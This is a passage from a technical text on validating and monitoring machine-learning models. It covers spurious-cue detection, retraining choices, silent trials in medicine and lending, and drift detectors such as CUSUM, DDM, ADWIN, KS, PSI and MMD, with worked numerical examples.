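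Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that situation. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the pictures of one class, j. To establish which networks relied on the cue, they used a paired test:

spurious score = P(answer is j after adding the cue | answer was not j before)

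They treated a network as flawed if this score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1.

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when it did not. The researchers scored each map by how closely it matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On the dog pictures, four kinds of map scored 0.71 to 0.88 for flawed networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones, so a viewer could hardly have told the two groups apart. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for those cues by name, and it did not detect the blur.

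In another experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
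|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that clearly rejected the flawed model was the one that received a warning and saw TCAV results. The maps had some effect, since people who saw them rated the flawed model a point lower than people who saw only predictions. These are median ratings, so they don't show how many participants identified the cue.

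Newer methods use statistics instead of a viewer's judgement. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each of three models, and tests whether the rankings differ by more than chance across a whole dataset. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) examines classifiers that use an image and a text, and flags predictions that rely unusually heavily on one of them. In its experiments, planting a marker in the image raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every case with a planted image cue and 73.8% of those with a planted text cue, with no false alarms.

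Both the markers and the comparison cases without them were artificial, which makes detection easier. If most of a hospital's real images contain a cue, heavy reliance on it will look normal, so the method will probably not flag it. Once someone suspects a particular cue and can add or remove it, a paired test shows more directly than any map whether the model relies on it.

### Choosing among retrained models

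If a pipeline is underspecified, some of the models it returns may meet a requirement that others fail. Developers can therefore train several and choose. How many they need depends on how rare the good ones are. If a share p of training runs gives an acceptable model, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

That is 5 runs if half of the models are acceptable, 14 if a fifth are and 29 if a tenth are. The same numbers apply to finding at least one bad model when checking whether a pipeline is safe to rerun.

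Training 14 models takes 14 times as much compute as training one, which is easy for a loan model but impractical for the largest language models. Repeating only the final stage of training takes less compute but may miss variation that arises earlier.

To choose a model, developers can discard any whose held-out score is worse than the best by more than a small margin, run the stress tests on the rest, and keep those that meet every requirement. They should then confirm their choice on new stress cases, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. If every model fails in the same way, the cause may be structural, and training more models is unlikely to help.

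Experts can supply requirements that are missing from the data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses doctors' experience this way for prostate cancer models.

When two candidate models remain, the cases on which they disagree are the most informative. If they disagree on 2% of cases, a developer can run both on about 1,000 random unlabeled cases to find about 20 disagreements, then label only those. If one model is right in 15 of the 20 and the other in 5, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because two equally good models would split at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. When the correct answer is certain, a single case can be enough to reject a rule. For example, a rule that uses the bird and a rule that uses the background would classify a water bird on land differently.

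Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure for auditing a network. The procedure starts with all the simple descriptions of the network that fit its behaviour on ordinary data. It finds the smallest edit to an input that makes two of these descriptions predict clearly different outputs, runs the edited input through the network, and discards every description that predicted the wrong output. It repeats these steps until no edit below a set size makes any two of the remaining descriptions clearly disagree.

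Researchers tested the procedure on pictures of three coloured digits, in which large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Networks trained on up to 60,000 such pictures made no errors on held-out ones, but they had learned to use the colours. When the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from the correct, shape-based label 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to determine how a network would respond to all the small edits allowed. The total size of these edits was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for edits chosen at random. The final answer was correct whenever the true description was among the candidates.

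### Do stress tests become benchmarks in their turn?

Developers can train a model to pass a published stress test. Chen and colleagues produced images with covered regions, which could have served as a stress test, but used them as training data. After that training, a good score on similar images would be weak evidence that the model can handle other kinds of missing information.

Training for a test is harmless when the test covers the whole requirement. If a bank requires that applicants' names never affect its decisions, and the test draws from all the names that its customers have, a model trained to pass does what the bank wants. But if a test swaps the backgrounds of images using a fixed set of 50, a model trained to pass may learn to ignore only those 50. A developer can check for this by adding backgrounds from a new source. If 1% of answers change with the old backgrounds and 9%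 with the new ones, the model has fitted the backgrounds in the test and has not learned to ignore backgrounds in general.

The objection is harder to answer when everyone overlooks the same weakness. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks that broke an assumption shared by all their candidate descriptions. Their procedure tests only points on which the candidates disagree, so it never checked this assumption. When they allowed both changes to the network's internal activity and larger edits, 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty more checks chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

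Developers should therefore keep some random checks outside any list of known weaknesses. To have a probability of 1 − β of catching a fault that affects a share ρ of the possible checks, they need about

n = ln(1/β) / ρ

or 60 checks for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of them. The checks must also be new each time, because a fixed set would again give developers something to fit. Even then, random checks can only find faults among the kinds of input that someone thought to include.

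### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a finished model runs on live data in the place where it will be used, but the people making decisions do not see its predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Developers can't have fitted the model to these cases, because the cases did not exist during training. The predictions also can't change the outcomes, which removes the feedback loop that distorts records once a model is in use.

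Campanella, Croken and colleagues built software for running silent trials in pathology. In *STEP* (2026), they list faults that old data can hide. An input may appear in the finished record but be unavailable when the model has to make its prediction, or the hospital's live system may process data differently from the researchers' copy. A correct result may also arrive too late to be useful. They cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

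*The silent trial* describes a silent trial, run from August to December 2020, of a model that uses kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants need surgery for a blockage. The clinical team treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. The researchers then used the results to refine the model. This was sensible, but it turned the trial's cases into development data, so the refined model needs another trial.

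*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent trial outside medicine. A model trained on data up to 1 September 2022 listed the 100 people it ranked as most at risk of becoming homeless within 12 months, while the existing process still determined who received rental assistance. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, in line with the rate of about 20% the researchers had expected. With only 100 people, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 31%.

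Twelve people on the list received rental assistance anyway. If that help kept some of them housed, more than 22 people were at risk. The researchers also report that the model would have directed help to 17 people the existing process missed.

The trial can't show whether help would have kept those 17 people housed, because they did not receive it. The researchers planned a randomised trial to measure that by comparing the model with the existing process. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to predictions once they see them. And because the outcomes take a year to observe, the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed by the time the model goes into use.

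## Detecting drift when correct answers arrive

Once a model is in use, developers usually keep receiving correct answers, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient recovered. For each prediction, they can record e_i = 1 if it was wrong and e_i = 0 if it was right. Most drift detectors that use labels monitor this sequence, called the error stream. A lasting rise in errors means that the distribution has changed, though not necessarily P(Y|X).

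A lasting rise in errors is hard to tell from chance. A model that is wrong 10% of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 cases, but 5 or 15 would not be unusual. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a measure over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. With 100 cases a week and a limit of three standard deviations, the chart allows up to 10 + 3 × 3 = 19 errors. If the error rate rises to 15%, only about one week in ten will exceed that limit. Because the limit applies to each week separately, six slightly bad weeks in a row would not raise an alarm.

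### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess errors. It starts at S₀ = 0, and after each labelled case

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + e_i − p₀ − K)

where p₀ is the normal error rate and K is an allowance, usually half of the rise that the developers want to detect. The alarm goes off when S_i exceeds a threshold H.

Suppose p₀ is 10% and the developers want to detect a rise to 20%, so K is 0.05. Each error adds 0.85 to the sum and each correct prediction subtracts 0.15. At an error rate of 10%, the sum falls by 0.05 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. At 20%, it rises by 0.05 per case. With H = 5, the alarm comes roughly 80 to 100 cases after the change, and chance runs of errors cause a false alarm about every 2,000 cases. Each extra unit of H adds about 20 cases to the delay but multiplies the gap between false alarms by about 2.4.

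Hospitals already use CUSUM to monitor surgeons. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes in which a bad outcome adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) and a good one adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), where θ₀ is the normal rate of bad outcomes and θ₁ is the rate to detect. If θ₀ is 10% and θ₁ is 20%, the weights are 0.69 and −0.12, which are in nearly the same ratio as 0.85 and −0.15.

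For a model that predicts probabilities, developers can replace e_i − p₀ with y_i − f(x_i), the outcome minus the predicted risk. If the bank's estimates are right for both salaried and self-employed borrowers, the sum doesn't drift upwards when self-employed borrowers become more common. If the default rate among the self-employed rises from 12% to 20% while the model still predicts 12%, each of them adds 0.08 to the sum on average, before the allowance is subtracted. The sum is therefore a better indicator of a change in P(Y|X) than the error rate, although it also changes when a group whose estimates were wrong from the start becomes more common.

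### CUSUM on clinical models

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) simulates a daily performance score that drops from 0.86 to 0.83, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.05. The table gives H and K in standard deviations.

| H | K | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 27 days | 404 days |
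| 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 | 1 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The drop is 0.6 standard deviations, so an allowance of 0.6 cancels it. After the change, the sum has no upward trend and crosses the threshold only by chance. If the allowance K is set to half the drop, as is usual, then K = 0.3 and a standard approximation gives a detection delay of about 28 days instead of 37 for the same rate of false alarms.

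Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, used CUSUM to monitor the share of mammography exams that a breast cancer detection model classified as negative. When an abrupt drift moved this share by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected it within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms.

That is fast, but the drift was large. If a model calls 85% of exams negative and a clinic does 40 exams a day, the standard deviation of the daily share of negative calls is 5.6 percentage points, so 1.5 standard deviations is 8.5 points. Monitoring this share doesn't require correct answers, which helps when missed cancers take a long time to appear. But the share can change because fewer patients have cancer, and it can stay the same while the model gets worse.

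*KAISEN* (2026) tested a system for auditing clinical risk models in 48 simulated runs on 16 diseases. Raising the alarm threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also increased the average detection delay from 1.5 to 2.9 time windows and reduced the number of drifts detected from 41 to 38.

All 59 false alarms came from 11 of the runs. One possible reason is that a sum can stay above its threshold for several windows. Another is that CUSUM needs an estimate of the normal level before monitoring begins, and that estimate may have been poor. An error rate of 10% measured on 200 cases has a standard error of 2.1 points, so developers could set p₀ to 8% by mistake. The sum in the earlier example would then fall by only 0.03 per case when nothing is wrong, and false alarms would become more frequent.

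### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, needs no estimate of the normal rate in advance. After each case i, it computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation:

s_i = √( p_i(1 − p_i) / i )

It stores the values at which p_i + s_i was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two rules:

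- warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

When the error rate reaches the warning level, the program starts saving new cases. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, the program trains a new model on the cases saved since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, the program treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has made exactly 100 errors in its first 1,000 cases. Then p_min = 0.10 and s_min = √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. The error rate now rises to 20%. After n more cases, on average,

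p = (100 + 0.20n) / (1,000 + n)

At n = 240, p is 0.1194 and s is 0.0092. Their sum is 0.1286, just over the drift level. The next table repeats this calculation for smaller rises and for other multiples of s_min.

| New error rate | 2 s_min | 3 s_min | 4 s_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 110 cases | 240 cases | 410 cases |
| 15% | 260 cases | 700 cases | 1,690 cases |
| 12% | 1,890 cases | never | never |

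A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Because the left side of the rule includes s_i, the measured error rate has to rise by only about one, two or three standard deviations for the three columns. In a stable stream, the chance that it is that far above the true rate at any one moment is 16%, 2.3% and 0.1%. DDM checks after every case, so the chance of at least one false alarm is higher.

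DDM also reacts more slowly the longer a model has worked well, because p_i averages over the whole history. If the rise to 20% came after 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, the alarm would take about 640 cases. A lucky start can cause a false alarm. A model with a 10% error rate has a 4% chance of making no errors in its first 30 cases. If DDM starts checking at that point, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the first error sets off the alarm.

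Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with known changes. On one, where the correct classification reversed halfway through, a decision tree's final error was 8.1% with detection and 49.0% without it. Detection made little difference for a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on most datasets. DDM raised no alarms on census data collected at a single point in time.

They also used records from an Australian electricity market, where the task was to predict every half hour whether the price was above or below its average over the last 24 hours. On the final day, a tree trained on the data that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4%, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. But a day has only 48 half-hours, so the trees made 5 and 9 errors. Over the final week, the rates were 19.9% and 23.5%.

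A later variant, EDDM, monitors the number of cases between errors instead of the error rate. According to Khan and Sadaoui, it is better than DDM at detecting gradual changes but worse at detecting sudden ones, and it raises more false alarms when the data is noisy.

### ADWIN

DDM compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far, whereas ADWIN (adaptive windowing) compares an older and a newer part of a window of recent cases. Bifet and Gavaldà designed ADWIN so that users don't have to guess how quickly their data will change (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007).

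After each new case, ADWIN considers every way of cutting the window of n cases into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two error rates differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of dropping data at any one step when the error rate hasn't changed. ADWIN repeats the check until no cut exceeds the bound. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. Developers can use the remaining data to retrain the model.

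In the DDM example, the best cut is at case 1,000, where the two rates differ by 0.10. With δ = 5%, that difference exceeds the bound after about 1,580 new cases. A common version of ADWIN uses a bound that also depends on the variance of the errors and would need about 670. Both are slower than DDM, which needs 240, but ADWIN's bound has to hold for every possible cut and, unlike DDM's threshold, limits false alarms to a stated rate.

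### Waiting for the label

None of these methods can detect drift before the correct answers are known. The delay before an alarm is the label delay plus the time needed to collect enough labelled cases. Suppose the bank makes 20 loans a day and waits a year before it counts a loan as good or bad. DDM's 240 cases take 12 days to accumulate, so the alarm comes a year and 12 days after the change. By then the bank has made about 7,500 more loans.

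Solozobov calls this interval the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make. In medicine, the outcome may take months or years to appear. Regulated institutions also have to validate a new model before they release it, which delays the repair further.

The first labels to arrive can be misleading too. Four months after the bank makes 1,000 loans, perhaps 20 borrowers have defaulted and nobody has finished repaying. If the bank checks only the loans with known outcomes, it sees only defaults. If it counts the rest as repaid, the default rate looks much too low. It can get an earlier signal by comparing groups of loans at the same age, for example the shares of this spring's and last spring's borrowers who defaulted within four months.

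### Answers that never arrive

Some labels never arrive because the model's decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a bank refuses a loan, it can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Selective labels hide drift in one direction. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%. If the risk for an accepted group rises from 12% to 20%, the bank will see more defaults. If the risk for a refused group falls from 20% to 8%, the bank will have no outcomes that show the change, because it doesn't lend to that group, and it could go on turning away good customers for years.

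The same problem arises when AI works without a human check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals would then lose their usual audits, in which they look for discrepancies between readings. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

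Such a sample has to be large if misses are rare. If 0.5% of the cleared X-rays are in fact abnormal, radiologists who read 200 of them will find one on average. If the rate doubles, they will find two on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 X-rays, the expected numbers are 10 and 20, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The bank could similarly accept a random 1 in 50 of the applicants it would normally refuse. To estimate the error rate over all N applicants, it would weight each known outcome by the inverse of its chance of being observed, π_i:

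error rate = (1/N) Σ e_i / π_i

Each randomly accepted applicant then counts 50 times and each ordinary borrower once. With 5,000 refusals a year, the experiment would produce 100 loans. About 20 would default if the risk is still 20%, or about 8 if it has fallen to 8%, and the lender would have to absorb those losses to get this information.

Detectors can run on audited cases alone. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI judges, which grade the output of other clinical systems, such as software that writes notes on consultations. It proposes a CUSUM of how often clinicians disagree with the judge in random audits. An alarm could mean that the judge, the notes or the patients have changed.

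### The argument about windows

Some researchers doubt that drift detectors are useful even when labels are prompt and complete. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that drift detection is ill-posed because its result depends on which cases the detector compares. In their example, the average of a measurement rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that splits this period in half compares two averages about 5 apart, although the start and end differ by 10. A split near one end represents that end well but the other badly.

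Drift alarms on real data can rarely be verified, because usually nobody knows when the distribution changed. Researchers often cite better predictions after an alarm as evidence that the detector works. But an alarm usually triggers retraining on recent data, which can improve predictions even if the alarm was false.

To test this, Gower-Winter and colleagues ran detectors and simpler methods on 11 data streams. Each method predicted each case before receiving its correct answer. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class, and a random forest combines many decision trees. The table gives accuracy on three of the streams.

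| Method | Electricity | Insects, abrupt change | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 25.0% | 68.1% |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% | 53.6% | 69.6% |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 82.4% | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| Naive Bayes, reset on a schedule | 86.3% | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| Random forest, retrained on all past data | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.1% |
| Adaptive random forest, with detectors | 88.3% | 71.4% | 78.1% |

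On the electricity data, a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last answer beat naive Bayes with DDM. Prices that are above average in one half-hour are usually still above average in the next, so a method can score well by relying on recent answers. A high score on this stream is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found drift.

The results for naive Bayes give the clearest comparison because only the reset rule differs. DDM improved on never resetting in nine of the 11 streams and made no difference in the other two. But resetting on a schedule, usually every 60 cases, beat DDM in nine streams. DDM won on the two insect streams, by 7 and 13 points. These results are evidence that discarding old data helps, and that doing so on a schedule often works as well as using a detector.

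The choice of classifier mattered more. In eight of the 11 streams, the best method used no detector. The adaptive random forest, which uses detectors to replace its weaker trees, was best in the other three and had the best median rank overall. It had an advantage because it learned from each answer immediately, while the ordinary forests waited for a batch. When it also had to wait, its accuracy on the electricity data fell from 88.3% to 81.1%, below the 81.9% of a forest retrained only on recent cases.

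Detection is still well-posed for some uses. A hospital or bank often needs to know whether a model's error rate over the last 1,000 cases was above 12%, and that can be answered even though it may be impossible to settle whether the distribution changed at a particular moment. Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves write that detection is not pointless, and they want detectors to show where and how the data changed as well as when.

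### Benchmarks with planted drift

One response to the verification problem is to introduce drift deliberately. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled each of seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point. They did this 50 times for each dataset and type of change, and counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a set period. The table ranks some of the 14 detectors, with 1 as the best rank, on changes that gave one class the label of another without changing the inputs, which is pure concept drift.

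| Detector | Abrupt change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| CUSUM | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| DDM | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| ABCD(X), which uses only inputs | 13.1 | 13.1 |

SEED is related to ADWIN, and STEPD compares accuracy on the latest cases with accuracy on all earlier ones. Both did well on most types of change, though STEPD did so largely because it had been carefully tuned on the other datasets. Gradual changes were harder for most detectors.

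*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* claims that window-based methods are worse than CUSUM at finding small, gradual shifts. In the benchmark, ADWIN, which is window-based, ranked slightly ahead of CUSUM on all four types of gradual change. This doesn't refute the claim, because the planted changes were not necessarily small. The benchmark's classifier also kept learning from each new case, so its error rate could recover after a change. A fixed clinical model's errors would persist, which gives CUSUM more time to add them up.

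These results show that error-based detectors can find real changes in P(Y|X), and that some find them much more reliably than the best-known detectors do. Every label arrived immediately, so the results don't show how a detector would perform when labels are late or missing. Shuffling also removed the seasonal patterns and trends that cause false alarms in practice.

The strongest argument for detectors is that they can reduce how often a model is updated, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Khan and Sadaoui point out that updating only when something seems to have changed saves computing. Resetting naive Bayes every 60 cases meant about 755 resets over two and a half years of electricity data. A hospital that has to validate every new version could manage perhaps a few. Neither Gower-Winter and colleagues nor Cerqueira and colleagues compared a detector with a fixed schedule that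 retrains equally often, so it is still unclear whether alarms are a better guide to when to retrain.

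## Detecting change from the inputs alone

The bank has to wait a year to learn whether a borrower repaid, but it knows the borrower's income and debts on the day of the application. It can therefore compare recent applications with older ones long before it knows the outcomes. An alarm from this comparison is evidence that P(X) has changed, but not necessarily that the model has become worse.

The comparison needs a sample of recent cases and a reference sample, usually from the training data or the first weeks of use. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) found that some detectors keep the reference sample fixed and others let it slide forward just behind the recent cases. A sliding reference can miss a slow change because the two samples are always close in time. With a fixed reference, slow changes add up until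 the test detects them, but the alarms continue long after people know about the change.

### One input at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of one numerical input. For every value z, it takes the share of cases at or below z in each sample, F₁(z) and F₂(z), and finds the largest gap:

D = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

If the distribution has not changed, the probability of a gap at least this large is approximately

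p = 2 Σ_k (−1)^(k−1) exp(−2k²λ²), with λ = D √(nm/(n + m))

where n and m are the sample sizes and k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose 40% of 1,000 old applicants earn less than 30,000 a year, compared with 48% of 1,000 recent ones, and the gap is smaller at every other income. Then D is 0.08, λ is 1.79 and p is 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With samples of this size, any gap above 0.061 is significant at the 5% level.

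Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. In the procedure in Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, the user sorts the reference data into about ten bins of equal size and finds the share of recent cases that falls into each bin. If q_j is the reference share in bin j and p_j the recent share, then

PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

*Metric Hub* (2026) describes this as a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 when the shares are identical and has no upper limit.

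*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that a PSI below 0.1 is usually interpreted as no substantial change and one above 0.25 as a substantial change, following Lewis's credit scoring textbook. Many users set the alarm at 0.2. If the share of applicants in one of ten equal bins doubles from 10% to 20% and the other nine shrink equally, the PSI is 0.08, which counts as no substantial change.

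Rare categories have a much larger effect. A category that grows from 1% to 8% of applicants adds 0.15 to the PSI by itself, and a category that appears in only one of the samples makes it infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small bin can dominate the index and cause a false alarm. The related Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, but it is less sensitive to changes in the population.

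### All inputs together

Tests of single inputs can miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose high earners used to have the largest debts and now low earners do, while the overall distributions of income and debt stay the same. Neither KS nor PSI would show any change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect it by comparing whole cases. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are:

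κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the cases and σ sets the scale. The kernel is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is then

MMD² = (average κ among old cases) + (average κ among recent cases) − 2 × (average κ between old and recent cases)

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is close to 0. To find out how large it could be by chance, the user pools the cases, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a value at least as large as the original value. This takes a lot of computing, because 10,000 old and 10,000 recent cases form about 200 million pairs.

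Developers can also train a domain classifier, a model that classifies cases as old or recent. They train it on half of each sample and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy should be about 50% with equal numbers of old and recent cases. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 53.1% is significant at the 5% level. Developers must first remove inputs that trivially identify the date, such as an application number that rises over time.

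### How much these tests detect

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an early comparison of these methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. It tested ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class, each applied to 10%, 50% or all of the affected images. The table gives the share of shifts detected with different numbers of recent images.

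| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on a classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The method in the second row used an ordinary image classifier and compared the probabilities it gave to each of the ten classes on the original and new data. It did best overall, probably in part because it needs fewer tests. A digit image has 784 pixels, and to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each pixel was then tested at a threshold of about 0.006%, compared with 0.5% for each of the ten class probabilities. An organisation that already has a classifier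 can use its outputs to look for shifts with little extra work.

Even the best method often missed weak shifts. When researchers removed images of one class, the method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000.

A change in a small group is also hard to detect. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the masking effect in *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection*. If 2% of applicants are students, even a complete change in their incomes can produce a KS gap of at most 0.02. The bank would need about 9,200 applicants in each sample for that gap to be statistically significant. If it tested the students separately, 20 students in each sample would be plenty. Zhang and colleagues propose clustering the data to find such groups and monitoring each cluster separately.

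Lukats and colleagues tested more recent detectors on data streams. They found 61 publications but had to exclude 15 because the descriptions were not precise enough to rebuild the algorithm, and others for different reasons. In the end they tested seven detectors on 11 streams. Only one stream, with measurements of insects, had suitable records of when the distribution changed. For this stream they used the mean time ratio, which is

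(time between false alarms / detection delay) × (1 − share of changes missed)

The table gives the best result for four of the detectors, with times measured in cases.

| Detector | Between false alarms | Delay | Changes missed | Mean time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 |
| IBDD | 2,451 | 211 | 40% | 7.0 |

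D3, which uses a domain classifier, scored highest by a wide margin because it rarely raised a false alarm, although it missed three of the five changes. A hospital that must not miss a change might prefer BNDM, which found all five. These results are also optimistic, because Lukats and colleagues tried many settings for each detector and reported the best.

On the other streams, the researchers had to judge each detector by how much it helped a classifier that started afresh after each alarm. IBDD gave the highest accuracy on five of the 11 streams, mainly because it could raise alarms more often than the others. The ranking depended heavily on the measure, since detectors that raised few alarms did best when the researchers measured the gain in accuracy per alarm.

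Because of these results, Gower-Winter and colleagues included D3 and IBDD in the comparison described earlier, in which the best method on most streams used no detector.

### When the inputs stay the same

Suppose a fraud model classifies two equally common kinds of payment. Payments of kind A are fraudulent with probability 0.9 and those of kind B with probability 0.1. The model labels every A as fraud and every B as legitimate, so it is right 90% of the time. Then the fraudsters switch methods, and the two probabilities swap. The model's accuracy falls to 10%, but half of the payments are still A and half are still B.

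No test on the inputs can detect this change, however much data it uses. The chance of an alarm depends only on the distribution of the inputs, P(X), so if P(X) stays the same, so does the chance of an alarm. Monitoring the model's predictions does not help either, because a fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs. In this example, even the overall fraud rate is unchanged, at 50%.

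Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated the limit on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lender. Altering the inputs raised the PSI of the inputs by up to 1.84 and the PSI of the model's scores by up to 0.92. Altering only the outcomes changed none of the four measures, which was certain in advance because none of them uses outcomes. A dashboard built on these measures would therefore show no change during such a failure. On about 590,000 card transactions, the monitoring likewise detected every planted change that affected the inputs and none that affected only the outcomes.

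Detectors that use errors can catch concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but they have to wait for the correct answers. Tests on the inputs can still give an early warning, because real concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs. When a recession raises the risk of default, for example, applicants' incomes may fall too. But the size of the change in the inputs is a poor guide to the harm, since a small change in incomes can accompany a large change in risk, and vice versa.

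### When the inputs change and accuracy does not

The opposite error is to raise an alarm about a shift that doesn't affect performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their shift-detection tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs.

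The standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also differ, although people usually treat them as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The KS test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold, but the difference is hard to see and did no harm.

*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in business. The team monitored three models that forecast retail sales for each product at each shop. Every KS test they reported was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in practice, and the forecast errors stayed stable.

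The samples were so large that even tiny differences were statistically significant. With 332,000 cases in each sample, a gap of 0.0033 is significant at the 5% level, and with 13.5 million, a gap of 0.0005 is enough. On one day the gap in the first model's forecasts was 0.065, nearly 20 times the 0.0033 needed for significance, yet the share of forecasts below any given sales figure had changed by at most 6.5 percentage points.

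A significance test addresses whether two distributions are exactly equal. In a business they almost never are, and with enough data the test will detect the difference. Eck and colleagues therefore also computed the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

BC = ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

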